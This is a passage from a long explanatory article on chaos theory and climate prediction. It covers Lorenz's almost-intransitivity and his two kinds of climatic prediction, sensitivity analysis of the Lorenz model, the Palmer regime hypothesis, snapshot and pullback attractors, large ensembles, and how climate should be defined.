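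Lorenz mentioned a conjecture that the atmosphere, oceans and land together are almost intransitive over very long periods, with glacial and interglacial climates as the two regimes. Simple models could not test it, because a small adjustment to an uncertain constant could make a transitive model intransitive. Large models were physically more believable, but they ran at most about a hundred times as fast as real time, so simulating a thousand years would have taken at least ten. He had been pessimistic from the start. The Lorenz Center at MIT quotes him as saying in 1968 that climate "may or may not be deterministic" and that we will probably never know for sure.

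Slow changes can also come from a slow part of the system, such as sea-surface temperature, which varies more slowly than the weather above it. If different sea temperatures favour different weather, they can make one year or decade unlike the next. Lorenz preferred to reserve the term "almost-intransitivity" for slow changes with no obviously slow cause. The two are easy to confuse in practice, because someone studying the effect of the sea might attribute to it a change that the atmosphere would have produced anyway.

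They may also work together. In *Nondeterministic Theories of Climatic Change*, Lorenz reported that models of moderate size suggested that unusual weather could persist for a whole season. That would be long enough to leave the ocean unusually warm or cold, or the land under more snow than usual. The ocean or snow could then affect the atmosphere and produce much longer fluctuations.

Science of Doom quotes a description by James Hansen and colleagues of a 100-year run of their global climate model from the 1980s. The forcing stayed constant, so any changes in the simulated climate were unforced. The global mean temperature ended close to where it began, and its annual values had a standard deviation of 0.11°C, but it changed by about 0.4°C within one 20-year stretch. A 20-year average from that run could therefore differ from the model's long-run climate by an amount that matters, although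 the run does not show whether almost-intransitivity was responsible.

Researchers have also found almost-intransitivity in models of the atmosphere alone. The Arctic Oscillation is a large-scale shift of air pressure between the Arctic and the latitudes farther south. *Arctic Oscillation regime behavior in an idealized atmospheric circulation model* (2005) attributes shifts between regimes of this oscillation in a three-level model of the Northern Hemisphere to almost-intransitivity. This is some evidence that an atmosphere can be almost intransitive without a slow ocean, but the model is much simpler than the real atmosphere.

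Lorenz returned to the subject in 1990 in *Can chaos and intransitivity lead to interannual variability?* He now thought the real system was unlikely to be intransitive, because of the seasons. Suppose the atmosphere under permanent summer heating could settle into either of two circulations and keep it forever. In reality, summer ends, the heating pattern changes, and the circulation breaks up. If the following winter is chaotic, small differences have time to grow, and the next summer may bring the other circulation.

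Lorenz tested the idea in a very small model of the westerly winds and the large waves travelling in them. With the heating fixed at its summer value, the model was intransitive. The westerlies oscillated either weakly or strongly, and whichever pattern set in lasted. With the heating fixed at its winter value, the model was chaotic. When he let the heating follow the seasons, some summers had weak oscillations and others had strong ones. Freire, Bonatto and colleagues (2008) later studied the model's coexisting states in *Multistability, phase diagrams, and intransitivity in the Lorenz-84 low-order atmospheric circulation model*.

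The heating in Lorenz's experiment was the same every year, so nothing outside the model made one summer differ from another. A long enough run would show the proportion of summers of each kind, which is part of the model's climate. Which kind comes next depends on the state of the winds at the end of the chaotic winter.

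## Predicting how the statistics respond to a change

A long enough run gives the statistics of a model whose heating stays fixed or repeats every year. People worried about climate usually want to know how those statistics respond when the heating changes, and Lorenz gave this question its own name in 1975.

### Two kinds of prediction

Lorenz used the term "climatic prediction of the first kind" for a forecast of how the statistics of a long but finite span, such as a century, will change as the span moves forward in time. Examples include predicting whether the coming winter will be unusually cold, or whether average temperatures will fall from this century to the next.

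Lorenz's example of the second kind of prediction was the effect on climate of doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide (CO2). The answer is a forecast of the next century only if someone also predicts that the concentration will double. It does not concern the order in which atmospheric states occur, and it makes sense even for statistics over infinite time.

Later authors widened the first kind to include weather. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, describes it in its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) as predicting the actual properties of the climate system from a given initial state. The second kind is then predicting how the statistics respond to a change in external forcing.

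A prediction of the first kind starts from observations of the present and succeeds if the later state, or the spread of likely states, turns out as predicted. A prediction of the second kind starts from two forcings and succeeds if it gets the difference between the long-run statistics under each one right, even if no particular day matches. In a model, anyone can check the predicted difference by running both cases for a long time. The check is much harder for the real atmosphere because it has only one history.

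Lorenz did not think people could always get the kind of prediction they wanted. If CO2 really were about to double, they would mostly ask how the coming century would differ from the present one, which is a question of the first kind. The climate would probably change somewhat over a century even without extra CO2. He wrote that, lacking the skill to predict all of that, we might have to settle for the second kind.

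The two kinds of prediction can also be combined. Suppose a modeller fixes an unusual pattern of sea-surface temperature and finds out what weather goes with it. This is a prediction of the second kind, because the sea acts as an outside influence. If the real sea has this pattern today and changes slowly, the result becomes a forecast of the first kind for the coming season. How far ahead the forecast is useful depends less on how fast small errors grow than on how slowly large errors reach their full size.

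Lorenz also concluded that the easier it is to predict a climate from its present state, the harder it is to predict how its statistics respond to a change. If a climate rarely switches between two regimes, someone who knows the present regime can forecast the next century's averages quite well. But finding the effect of doubled CO2 on the full statistics would take model runs of many thousands of years, long enough to sample both regimes.

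### Raising the heating by one unit

In the Lorenz model, an obvious experiment of the second kind is to raise the heating parameter r and measure how the average of Z changes. Lea, Allen and Haine (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic system*, did this for values of r spaced 0.005 apart, with their longest runs lasting about 131 time units. Over a wide range of r, the average of Z plotted against r fell close to a straight line with a slope of 0.96. This held for all starting states except special ones such as the steady states.

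Increasing r from 28 to 29 should therefore raise the average of Z from 23.55 to about 24.5. The heat that the rolls carry rises in the same proportion, by about 4 percent. The change would not be noticeable in a single reading, since Z routinely varies by many units within one circuit.

A slope near 1 is plausible because the steady rolls sit at Z = r − 1, and the attractor around them rises with them. Lea and colleagues warn against inferring the response from the steady states in other systems, because a change in forcing can alter how much time a system spends in different states without moving its steady states much.

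The run also has to be long enough for the change to take effect. Extra heating acts first on Y, through the term rX, and only then on Z, through XY. Over a very short time t from a state with X = X₀, Y gains X₀t per unit of r and Z gains X₀²t²/2. The average of Z over the run therefore rises by only

X₀²t²/6

per unit of r. For X₀ = 8 and t = 0.01, that is about 0.001. Averaging over thousands of such short runs would not help, because every one of them ends too early.

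Lea and colleagues point to a climate calculation with the same weakness. In 1986, M. C. G. Hall used ten days of a global atmospheric model to estimate the effect of doubled CO2 and found near-surface warming of 0.12°C. In the mid-1990s, models with an interactive ocean gave 1.5 to 4.5°C. Hall had held the sea-surface temperature fixed, and the sea takes far longer than ten days to warm.

Slightly longer runs of the Lorenz model introduce a different error, due to chance. In runs of 2.26 time units, raising r from 57 to 57.175 lowered the average of Z because the two trajectories had separated and the one with the higher r happened to spend more time at low values. Even longer runs reduce this error. A modeller comparing two runs therefore needs a change in r large enough for its effect to exceed the chance error, but small enough for the response to stay roughly proportional to the change.

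### Why the derivative of one trajectory fails

Comparing runs is reliable but takes a lot of computation, since every parameter needs a new run and a climate model has many parameters. The adjoint method appears to need much less, because it works backwards through a single run and gives the derivative of one output, such as the average of Z, with respect to all the inputs at once.

Lea and colleagues computed these derivatives exactly for their runs. After 2.26 time units, some were near plus or minus 10,000. After 131 time units, they were of the order of 10¹⁰⁰, although the slope of the straight line was still 0.96. For r between 25 and 30, the derivatives grew at a rate of 0.933 per time unit, close to the Lyapunov exponent of 0.906 at r = 28, because the effect of a tiny change in r grows like any other small error.

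The two-line rule for successive peaks shows how such a huge derivative can coexist with a gentle response. Add a parameter p, and let each step subtract p from the current value, apply the old rule, and add p back. The values now spread evenly between p and 1 + p instead of between 0 and 1. From almost every start, their long-run average is 0.5 + p, so it rises by exactly 1 per unit of p. Here is what happens to individual sequences:

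| Step | p = 0, start 0.300 | p = 0.001, start 0.300 | p = 0.001, start 0.301 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.301 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.805 | 0.801 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| 6 | 0.800 | 0.865 | 0.801 |
| 7 | 0.400 | 0.273 | 0.401 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.545 | 0.801 |

With the start held at 0.300, raising p by 0.001 lowers the value at step 8 by 0.255. The derivative of that value with respect to p is −255, and its size roughly doubles with every further step. It correctly describes the effect of an extremely small change in p on that one value, but it doesn't predict the change in the rule's climate, which has moved up by 0.001.

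Wang, Hu and Blonigan (2012) explain the general case in *Least Squares Shadowing sensitivity analysis of chaotic limit cycle oscillations*. As the parameter increases, the average over a finite run zigzags, and its derivative jumps between enormous positive and negative values. Over any interval of practical width, these values must average out to the modest overall slope. A derivative of 10⁵⁰ can describe the curve only over steps smaller than about 10⁻⁵⁰, but ordinary computer arithmetic cannot distinguish 1 + 10⁻¹⁶ from 1.

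The problem also occurs in larger models. *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic ocean circulation model* repeated the comparison for a simulated ocean under different wind strengths. Direct comparison of runs converged to a stable answer whether or not the flow was chaotic, but the adjoint method converged only for non-chaotic flows.

### Letting the starting state move

The last column of the table shows a remedy. If the starting value rises by 0.001 along with p, the new sequence stays exactly 0.001 above the old one, so the derivative is 1 at every step. Changing the starting value is allowed because the long-run average does not depend on it.

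For this rule the right adjustment is obvious, but for most models it is not. Wang and colleagues find it by least squares shadowing. They begin with a reference trajectory u_r of the original equations. Among all trajectories u of the changed equations, they then look for the one that minimizes

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ [ |u(τ(t)) − u_r(t)|² + α²(dτ/dt − 1)² ] dt.

The first term is the squared distance between the two trajectories. The function τ(t) lets the new trajectory run slightly fast or slow, because changing the equations can lengthen or shorten its circuits and put the two out of step. The second term, weighted by α, limits this adjustment. For a very small change in the parameter, the problem becomes a system of linear equations that a computer solves for the whole trajectory at once, instead of stepping forward from a fixed start.

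Wang and colleagues tried this method on the Lorenz model with 20 random trajectories, each 50 time units long, at every value of r. Its estimates were more accurate than those from taking the difference between the averages of two runs of the same length with r two units apart. The method's error shrank as one over the square root of the run's length.

The theorem behind the method guarantees that a nearby trajectory exists if the system is uniformly hyperbolic. This means that the directions of stretching, squeezing and flow remain clearly separate at every state on the attractor, with definite rates of stretching and squeezing. The Lorenz model's attractor includes the state of rest, where there is no flow, so the theorem does not cover it. *Sensitivity analysis on chaotic dynamical system by Non-Intrusive Least Square Shadowing (NILSS)* (2016), which presents a later version of the method,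 acknowledges this but still reports useful results for r up to 45, a range over which the true slope is about 1.

Lea and colleagues used a simpler method. They cut a long run into short pieces and averaged the derivatives from each. With 299 pieces of 0.44 time units, they came within about 10 percent of the right slope over much of the range. Pieces of 0.1 time units gave answers that were too low everywhere, while pieces of 0.66 reduced the bias but increased the scatter. The pieces must be long enough for the response to develop but short enough that chaos doesn't swamp it. There may be no such length for a climate model with processes lasting from hours to centuries.

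### Smooth responses and sudden ones

Linear response theory sets out conditions under which a small change in forcing changes the long-run averages in proportion. For the average of Z in the Lorenz model, its formula is

d⟨Z⟩/dr = ∫₀^∞ ⟨X · ∂Z(t)/∂Y(0)⟩ dt.

Raising r by a small amount ε adds εX to the rate of change of Y, which continually nudges Y by tiny amounts. The factor ∂Z(t)/∂Y(0) is the change in Z, a time t later, per unit of nudge in Y. The angle brackets average the effect over the attractor, and the integral adds up the effects of all earlier nudges.

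Along one trajectory, the factor ∂Z(t)/∂Y(0) grows exponentially, but it is positive for some starting states and negative for others. If the theory applies, the positive and negative values cancel more completely in the average over starting states as t increases, because a nudged cloud of states eventually spreads over the attractor in the same way as the original cloud. The averaging has to come first, because following one trajectory for a long time and averaging afterwards gives the enormous numbers that Lea and colleagues found.

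David Ruelle proved that the long-run averages have such derivatives when a system is uniformly hyperbolic, which again leaves out the Lorenz model. For this model, Gianfelice reviews a weaker result called statistical stability. Adding a small constant push to the equations only slightly changes the distribution of successive peaks of a quantity much like Lorenz's Z, and the distribution returns to the original as the push shrinks to zero. This rules out a jump at the standard parameters but doesn't guarantee a derivative, because a continuous curve can be too jagged to have a slope.

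Lea and colleagues suspected this of the average of Z between r = 25 and r = 50, because the derivatives of their runs grew without limit. That inference doesn't hold in general, since the derivatives also grow without limit in the shifted two-line rule, where the long-run average has a slope of exactly 1. Their results are more encouraging, because any jaggedness in the long-run average was too small to disturb the straight line.

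At some values of r, however, the statistics jump. If the model starts in steady convection and the heating increases slowly, the average of Z equals r − 1 until it reaches 23.74 at r = 24.74, where the steady rolls become unstable and the model becomes chaotic. If the slope of 0.96 holds from r = 28 down to this threshold, the chaotic average there is about 20.4. A little more heating would therefore lower the average by about 3, and the slope just below the threshold would not predict this drop. Reducing the heating slightly would not bring the steady rolls back, because the chaotic motion survives down to about r = 24.06.

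Lea and colleagues report further breaks above r = 90, where the model switches in and out of periodic loops. They also note that the long-run mean in Lorenz's 1964 study was a highly discontinuous function of the parameter. In such a system, the estimated response depends on the size of the parameter change, no matter how small that change is.

### A weak push and two lobes

Raising r shifts both sides, or lobes, of the attractor upward and leaves the model spending equal time in each. Tim Palmer tried another sort of forcing in the 1990s, a weak constant push in a fixed direction. Corti, Molteni and Palmer (1999), in *Signature of recent climate change in frequencies of natural atmospheric circulation regimes*, give the equations:

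X′ = −10X + 10Y + 2.5 cos θ

Y′ = −XZ + 28X − Y + 2.5 sin θ

Z′ = XY − (8/3)Z

The angle θ sets the direction. The push is small, since the terms 10X and 10Y are typically about 80 in size.

Without the push, the model's states, after some smoothing in time, are equally dense at the centres of the two lobes. A push with θ = 90° changed the densities to 2.0 in one lobe and 3.4 in the other, and a push with θ = 180° changed them to 2.2 and 3.1. The centres of the lobes hardly moved. Setting the rates of change to zero confirms this for θ = 90°, since the steady rolls shift by less than 0.05 in X and about 0.3 in Z.

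Corti and colleagues attribute the contrast to the model being more sensitive in some places than in others. A small push has little effect near the centre of a lobe, but between the lobes, where neighbouring trajectories separate, it can determine which lobe comes next. Over many circuits, a slight bias there substantially changes the share of time spent in each lobe.

Palmer (1999), in *A Nonlinear Dynamical Perspective on Climate Prediction*, proposed that human influence on climate might work in the same way. The atmosphere has a few recurring circulation patterns, called regimes. Added greenhouse gases would then leave the regimes mostly unchanged but make some more common.

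Corti and colleagues tested this with monthly maps of the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, which has roughly half the atmosphere's mass below it. The maps covered the Northern Hemisphere from November to April between 1949 and 1994. After removing the seasonal cycle and slow trends, they found the two patterns that accounted for most of the remaining variation. They then measured how strongly each pattern appeared in every month, with the trends left in. The months clustered around four combinations of the two patterns' strengths.

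One of these clusters occurs with cold oceans and warm land. It was much more common in 1971–94 than in 1949–71, and the other three became rarer. All four stayed in about the same places. The same four clusters remained when years with El Niño or La Niña, the warm and cold phases of the tropical Pacific, were removed. Corti and colleagues concluded that much of the recent change in the hemisphere's circulation was a change in how often natural regimes occurred. They added that a resemblance to natural patterns is therefore no evidence against a human cause.

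This last point is sound, and the forced Lorenz model illustrates it well. The evidence that greenhouse gases changed the frequencies is much weaker. Two halves of a 45-year record can differ through internal variability alone, and Corti and colleagues left open whether humans caused the change. Their two patterns also explained only 27 percent of the month-to-month variation. The IPCC accepted a link between the observed changes and the warm-land pattern only "to some extent" in the *Working Group I* volume of its 2001 assessment.

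Kristian Strommen, a physicist at Oxford, discusses a further difficulty in *On the response of Euro-Atlantic regimes to forcing and the Palmer Hypothesis*. The hypothesis works very well from weeks to seasons, and forecasters use it routinely. Over decades, though, the regime patterns found by the usual methods change, which contradicts the hypothesis. In 2022, Strommen and two colleagues separated out variation in the jet stream's speed and found three regimes over the North Atlantic and Europe that were very stable, even in simulations of severe warming. Their frequencies hardly changed, but their persistence, or how long each one tends to last, changed dramatically.

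Strommen takes this as support for the hypothesis, if persistence counts as well as frequency. That condition substantially amends Palmer's original idea, which was that the frequencies would change. In these simulations they barely did.

Raising r in the Lorenz model changes the states and leaves their frequencies alone, so the model does not support a general rule that forcing changes only the frequencies. A constant push that acts only on Z also has no effect on the balance between the lobes, because the equations still treat the two directions of rotation alike. If the climate only visited its existing states in new proportions, no day could be hotter than the hottest the old climate allowed. In *Some reflections on the theoretical predictability of climate* (2005), Lorenz described changes in external conditions as producing new attractors, and internally caused change as shifts from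 one part of an attractor to another. Internal change can accompany forced change and make it harder to detect.

### Two weeks and a century

Lorenz's 1963 paper ruled out predicting the distant future state of the atmosphere "by any method" from imperfect knowledge of its present state. Christopher Monckton, a British critic of mainstream climate science, applies those words to the climate. Skeptical Science's *Chaos theory and global warming* quotes his argument that the paper ruled out accurate long-term climate prediction, and that the UN's climate panel admits the climate is chaotic. This is a version of the objection that if nobody can forecast the weather two weeks ahead, nobody can forecast the climate a century ahead.

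In *Advancing Our Understanding*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2001 assessment, Moore, Gates and colleagues call the climate a coupled nonlinear chaotic system and reject distant forecasts of the first kind, concluding that "long-term prediction of future climate states is not possible". The mathematician Christopher Essex put this sentence on a lecture slide but left out the next one, in which Moore and colleagues recommend using ensembles of model runs to predict "the probability distribution of the system's future possible states" instead.

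The objection rests on the premise that forecasting an average requires forecasting the days that make it up. The Lorenz model is a counterexample. Forecasts of its state soon become useless, yet increasing r from 28 to 29 raises the average of Z over the next million time units by about 0.96, almost regardless of the starting state. Monckton also mentions that forecasts only six weeks ahead can be the opposite of what happens. Those forecasts try to predict how the weather will develop from its current state, so their failure is little evidence about whether we can predict how its statistics respond to a change.

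The seasons are a familiar example. We can predict that Riyadh will be hotter next July than next January, without knowing the weather on any day of either month, because it will get more sunlight in July. This shows that some long-range predictions are possible. It doesn't show that a particular calculation of the response to CO2 is right, because we have experience of many Julys in Riyadh but no temperature records from a modern world with doubled CO2.

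In *Chaos and Climate*, Annan and Connolley (2005) write that chaos matters greatly for weather forecasting but, on the evidence, much less for predicting climate. People often shorten this to the slogan that weather is an initial-value problem and climate a boundary-value problem, meaning that weather depends on the starting state and climate on outside conditions. Science of Doom points out that the statistics are well defined only if the system is transitive, which the Lorenz model is not at r = 24.5. The IPCC conceded in 2007 that projections of the second kind, once thought independent of the starting state, tend to fall into clusters that depend on it.

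A real century is also finite, and its forcing changes throughout. Its average will include some internal variability as well as the response to the forcing, which is why the 2001 assessment warned that projections for the 21st century may depend partly on the starting state.

A model may get the response to a change wrong even when that response is perfectly predictable. At r = 30, the three equations have a well-defined chaotic climate, but the two-dimensional fluid they approximate settled into steady rolls in simulations by Park and colleagues. Longer runs or better starting values would not correct this error.

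For the real climate, the IPCC's 2007 report attributes the uncertainty in predictions of the second kind mainly to errors in the models. In the 1990s, estimates of the warming from doubled CO2 ranged from 1.5 to 4.5°C. Model errors explain this range better than chaos does, since chaos doesn't make one model's long-run average warming three times another's. In 2001, Moore and colleagues named clouds as the largest single source of uncertainty in the estimates, and could not say whether changes in clouds would strengthen or weaken the warming.

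## Climate while the forcing keeps changing

Every long-run average discussed so far came from a model whose heating stayed fixed or repeated each year. Greenhouse gas concentrations on Earth keep rising, so no level of forcing lasts long enough to produce a long record. A run that covers several decades mixes weather from different levels of forcing, and extending the run adds more levels.

A seasonal cycle alone is easy to handle. If sunlight repeated exactly every year and nothing else changed, the states on each 1 July would form a sequence with an ordinary attractor and ordinary statistics. Daron and Stainforth (2015), in *On quantifying the climate of the nonautonomous Lorenz-63 model*, tested a version of this by varying the heating parameter r between 25 and 31 once per time unit. The distribution from one run of 10,000 time units was almost identical to the distribution from 10,000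 copies of the model followed through a single cycle. This method fails when the forcing rises steadily, because there is no repeating cycle to sample.

### Many copies under one history

When the forcing keeps changing, many parallel runs can replace one long run. A large number of copies of the system start from different states in the distant past and follow the same history of forcing, with the same sunlight, volcanic eruptions and greenhouse gases in each year. If the copies started early enough, their distribution on a chosen date no longer depends on their starting states. Physicists call the set of states the copies occupy on that date the snapshot attractor, and the sequence of snapshots over all dates the pullback attractor.

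"Pullback" refers to the limit in the definition. An ordinary attractor is what trajectories approach as time runs on to infinity, but by then the forcing will have changed. The pullback definition keeps the date t fixed and moves the starting date t₀ further and further back:

distance between X(t; t₀) and A(t) → 0  as t₀ → −∞

Here X(t; t₀) is the state at date t of a copy that started at t₀, and A(t) is the snapshot attractor. The copies also define a probability distribution μₜ for each date, which replaces the invariant measure. The average of Z on that date is ∫ Z dμₜ, taken over copies instead of over time.

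Tél, Bódai and colleagues (2019), in *The Theory of Parallel Climate Realizations*, point out that elementary calculus already includes a simple case. Suppose the temperature T of a shallow sea moves towards a target that rises steadily at a rate c, so that T′ = (ct − T)/τ. If the sea starts at temperature T₀ at time t₀, the solution is

T(t) = c(t − τ) + [T₀ − c(t₀ − τ)] e^(−(t − t₀)/τ).

Only the second term depends on the start, and it vanishes as t₀ moves further into the past, leaving the line c(t − τ), which is the pullback attractor. If the target rises by 0.02°C a year and τ is ten years, the sea on this line is always 0.2°C cooler than the target. Holding the forcing at today's value and waiting for the sea to settle would therefore give a temperature 0.2°C too warm for today.

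In a chaotic system, the copies never settle onto a single line, because small differences between them keep growing. Only their distribution converges.

The idea took a long time to reach climate science. Leith argued in 1978 that parallel histories should define the state of the climate, but he lacked the mathematics to develop it. In 1990, Romeiras and colleagues showed that one long run of a randomly disturbed system traces a fuzzy shape, while many copies subjected to the same disturbances form a sharp fractal pattern at each instant. Chekroun, Simonnet and Ghil (2011) computed such patterns for the Lorenz model with added noise. In 2012, Bódai and Tél applied the concept to a steady drift in forcing, writing that "climate change can be seen as the evolution of snapshot attractors".

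According to *Mathematical and Physical Ideas for Climate Science* (2013), one advantage of the method is that it needs no response formulas. A prediction of the second kind can compare two sets of copies at the same date, one set under each forcing history, however much the histories differ.

### Turning up the heating in the Lorenz model

Suppose r rises steadily from 25 to 31 over 600 time units, or by 0.01 per time unit. Daron and Stainforth did not run this case, but their results for fixed values of r show what to expect. With 10,000 copies, they found a mean Z of 20.5 at r = 25 and 26.4 at r = 31. The slope between those points is about 0.98, close to the 0.96 that Lea and colleagues measured.

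They also started copies in four separate regions of phase space and measured how long each group's distribution remained distinguishable from the long-run one. At r = 28, this took 30 to 40 time units. In the drifting case, r would rise by at most 0.4 in that time, so the copies should stay close to the distribution for the current value of r. Interpolating between the two measured means gives the following averages, leaving out chance errors:

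| Time | r | Mean Z over the copies | Mean Z of one run over the last 200 time units | Mean Z of one run since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 27 | 22.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| 400 | 29 | 24.4 | 23.5 | 22.5 |
| 600 | 31 | 26.4 | 25.4 | 23.5 |

The average since the start falls further behind the current climate as the run gets longer. The average over the last 200 time units is always about 1 too low, because it describes the climate of 100 time units earlier. A shorter window would lag less but contain fewer circuits, so chance would affect it more.

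The average over copies also has a chance error. The standard deviation of Z is at most about 9 at r = 28, so the mean of 10,000 copies is typically within 0.09 of the true value. The mean of 40 copies could easily be off by 1.4, so 40 copies at one instant are too few to reliably detect the effect of raising r by 1.

The drift also lets the model reach new states. The highest Z among Daron and Stainforth's copies was 41.0 at r = 25 and 50.9 at r = 31, while the lowest rose only from 2.5 to 3.4.

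When r changes faster, its current value may not determine the current climate. When r swung between 25 and 31 once per time unit, about the time of one circuit, the distribution at the moments when r passed through 28 was very different from the one for r fixed at 28. Swings ten times as fast or ten times as slow had little effect. Daron and Stainforth then used an irregular forcing and its mirror image, which pass through r = 28 at the same moments. The distributions at those moments differed substantially, so the climate depended on how the forcing had reached its present value.

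They concluded that the idea of a changing attractor is unhelpful. That is a good argument against treating a changing climate as a series of fixed-forcing attractors, but the snapshot attractor already depends on the whole history. Their own results support the snapshot attractor, because the four groups of copies still converged to one changing distribution under irregular forcing, within only about 20 time units.

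### From westerly winds to climate models

Drótos, Bódai and Tél (2015), in *Probabilistic concepts in a changing climate*, applied the method to Lorenz's small model of the westerly winds, in which he had found two kinds of summer. They weakened the temperature contrast between equator and pole over 150 years, roughly as rapid Arctic warming is doing near the ground. Tél and colleagues describe a run with a million copies, started 250 years before the change. The influence of the starting states became negligible within five years. After that, the distribution of winds changed substantially from one decade to the next. The average wind rose slightly, with strong irregular swings, but the trend was almost invisible in any single copy.

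A stronger average wind is surprising because the temperature contrast drives the westerlies. Maraldi, Dijkstra and Ghil (2025), in *Intraseasonal atmospheric variability under climate trends*, tried both a rising and a falling contrast in the same model. The energy in the travelling waves rose and fell with the contrast, but the wind did not always do so. A trend could also turn chaotic behaviour into a regular oscillation, or the reverse. The model has only three variables, so these results are useful as warnings about what a trend can do, but not as forecasts for the real jet stream.

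Tél and colleagues found the same convergence in 40 copies of PlaSim, a global climate model of intermediate complexity with about 100,000 variables. They tracked the annual temperature in the Carpathian Basin before, during and after a century in which carbon dioxide doubled from 360 to 720 parts per million. The copies began at about 5°C, an artificial value, and took some 150 years to settle at about 2°C, long before the doubling began. The researchers started two more groups of copies centuries later, one shortly before the doubling and one after it, and each joined the first group's average after about 150 years.

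Halfway through the doubling, the average was 3.8°C. Tél and colleagues gave the permitted range as 2 to 6°C, with practically no chance of a value outside it. If the range comes from the 40 copies alone, that claim is too confident, because a forty-first copy would have a 2 in 41 chance, or about 5 percent, of being warmer or colder than all the others.

The copies can also show how relationships between places change. At first in the same experiment, a large pressure difference between the Azores and Iceland went with cooler and drier Mediterranean winters. By the time carbon dioxide had doubled, the link with temperature had practically disappeared, while the link with rainfall was unchanged. A correlation calculated over the whole period would have hidden the change in the temperature link.

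### Large ensembles

Climate centres now produce such parallel histories with their most detailed models. They call each set of runs a single-model initial-condition large ensemble. Every run uses the same model and the same forcing but starts from a different state. Most ensembles have between ten and a hundred members. Modellers usually branch these from one existing run by making small changes to its state at a chosen date.

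Because of chaos, small changes are enough to make the runs in an ensemble diverge. Drótos and Bódai (2025), in *On defining climate by means of an ensemble*, branched a PlaSim run 192 times by altering the surface pressure by about a thousandth of a hectopascal, or a millionth of its normal value. They compared these runs with an ensemble that had started 610 years earlier, and at a point in the Southern Ocean the two averages practically coincided after 40 years. Until then, the branched runs did not represent the model's full range of possible weather, so modellers should discard the early years. Tél and colleagues complain that several published analyses have not done so.

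The spread among ensemble members shows how much of an observed trend could be chance. For instance, the Walker circulation, an east–west loop of air over the tropical Pacific, has apparently strengthened in recent decades. The forcing affects this circulation only very weakly in the Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble, so Tél and colleagues report that the strengthening is probably mostly internal variability. An analyst with only one run, or only the observations, might have mistaken it for a response to greenhouse gases.

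Ensembles of this size are too small for some purposes. Daron and Stainforth suggested in earlier work that describing a model's climate might take several hundred members. The average of 40 members has a typical error of about one sixth of the spread between them, which may be good enough for global temperature but not for rainfall in one valley. Estimating rare extremes takes many more runs.

The deep ocean is a harder problem because it takes about a thousand years to adjust. Nearly all large ensembles start every member with the same deep ocean. The Max Planck Institute's Grand Ensemble is an exception, with members that start from different years of a control run almost 4,000 years long in which the forcing is fixed at 1850 conditions. But some starting states are only six years apart, so their oceans are far from independent.

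### Which distribution counts as the climate?

Climate is usually defined as the statistics of weather over 30 years, which the IPCC calls the classical averaging period. These statistics can be calculated from observations alone. But if the temperature is rising by 0.2°C per decade, the average of the last 30 years is 0.3°C below the temperature expected now. Centring the window on today would remove this error for a steady trend, but it would require records from the next 15 years. A window also counts the trend as variability, and it can miss changes in the real variability.

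In a laboratory experiment, Vincze and colleagues repeated a run nine times in a rotating tank of water, a setup derived from Fultz's and Hide's experiments. Halfway through each run, they began to reduce the temperature difference across the tank. Within single runs, the size of the fluctuations over windows of about eight minutes did not differ significantly before and after the change, but the spread between the nine runs at each instant changed markedly. Nine runs is a small sample, but one run would not be enough to measure that spread.

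Longer records don't solve the problem. Drótos, Bódai and Tél (2016), in *Quantifying nonergodicity in nonautonomous dissipative dynamical systems*, measured the difference between time averages and ensemble averages. Under constant forcing, the difference shrinks slowly as the averaging window grows. In the PlaSim climate model, the time average of the Carpathian temperature takes about 200 years to come within 0.1°C of the ensemble average. Under a steady trend, a longer window reduces the random error in the time average but increases the systematic error.

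Defining climate as the ensemble distribution avoids these faults because the definition applies to a single date. Its weakness is that observers can see only one member of the ensemble, the Earth's actual history. The other members exist only in models, so an error in the model changes the distribution.

The philosophy paper *On defining climate and climate change* (Werndl, 2016) sets out five requirements for a definition of climate. The definition should be applicable to observations, classify different climates correctly, not depend on what we happen to know, work for the past, present and future, and be mathematically well defined. Werndl rejects the ensemble definitions and proposes using the distribution over time within a regime of varying external conditions. Sunlight and volcanic activity may fluctuate within a regime, and a new climate begins when the regime changes. This works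 well for comparing an ice age with the present interglacial, but less well for the present century, because a steady rise in greenhouse gases has no natural point at which one regime ends and the next begins.

Even in a perfect model, the ensemble definition has another problem, because some copies that started in the distant past have oceans quite unlike today's. In *The evolution of a non-autonomous chaotic system under non-periodic forcing*, de Melo Viríssimo, Stainforth and Bröcker (2023) object that the pullback attractor therefore ignores what we know about the present state and is uninformative about the next few decades. They propose following only copies that start near today's state, and call the states these copies can reach the "evolution set". In their five-variable model, which couples Lorenz's model of the westerlies to a simple ocean model, the winds spread over their full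 range within a few years, but the ocean's temperature took much longer and its salinity longer still.

Drótos and Bódai reply that a definition based on what we know would give each research group its own "personal climate". As a compromise, they suggest fixing the slow parts of the system, such as the deep ocean, in their actual state and letting the faster parts spread out fully. This gives a single answer if the two time scales are far enough apart. The upper ocean adjusts over a few decades and the deep ocean about ten times more slowly, which they consider encouraging but not conclusive. Under their definition, a slow change in the deep ocean could alter the climate without any change in forcing. Isolating the effect of greenhouse gases would require comparing the forced ensemble with one that has the same ocean but constant forcing.

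The ensemble distribution is the right target for predictions of the second kind because it separates the response to forcing from chance variations in a single history. Thirty-year averages are best treated as estimates of that distribution. They work well where the trend is steady and internal variability is small, as with global mean temperature, but poorly for regional rainfall or winds.

Observations can still test an ensemble indirectly, since the observed record should look like one more member of it. HUN-REN's *Where are the coexisting parallel climates?* (2023) describes a stricter criterion from Herein, Haszpra and Tél, by which some models have been reliable over recent decades for global quantities such as mean surface temperature. A model that is reliable for these quantities may still have the wrong spread for a particular region.

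### When the copies end up in different climates

A change in forcing can also move a system from one attractor to another, which climate scientists call tipping. In the Lorenz model, for example, steady rolls and chaos are both possible at r = 24.5. Suppose many copies of the model start there with nearly steady rolls, each disturbed by a slightly different amount, and r rises briefly to 28, so that their swings grow. When r returns to 24.5, copies whose swings are still small settle back into steady convection, with Z at 23.5, while those whose swings have grown too large remain chaotic, with a mean Z of about 20. If half the copies went each way, the overall mean would be about 21.8, which is not the mean of either climate.

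The share of copies that tips depends on how strong the extra heating is and how long it lasts. If r stays at 28 long enough, every copy with any disturbance becomes chaotic.

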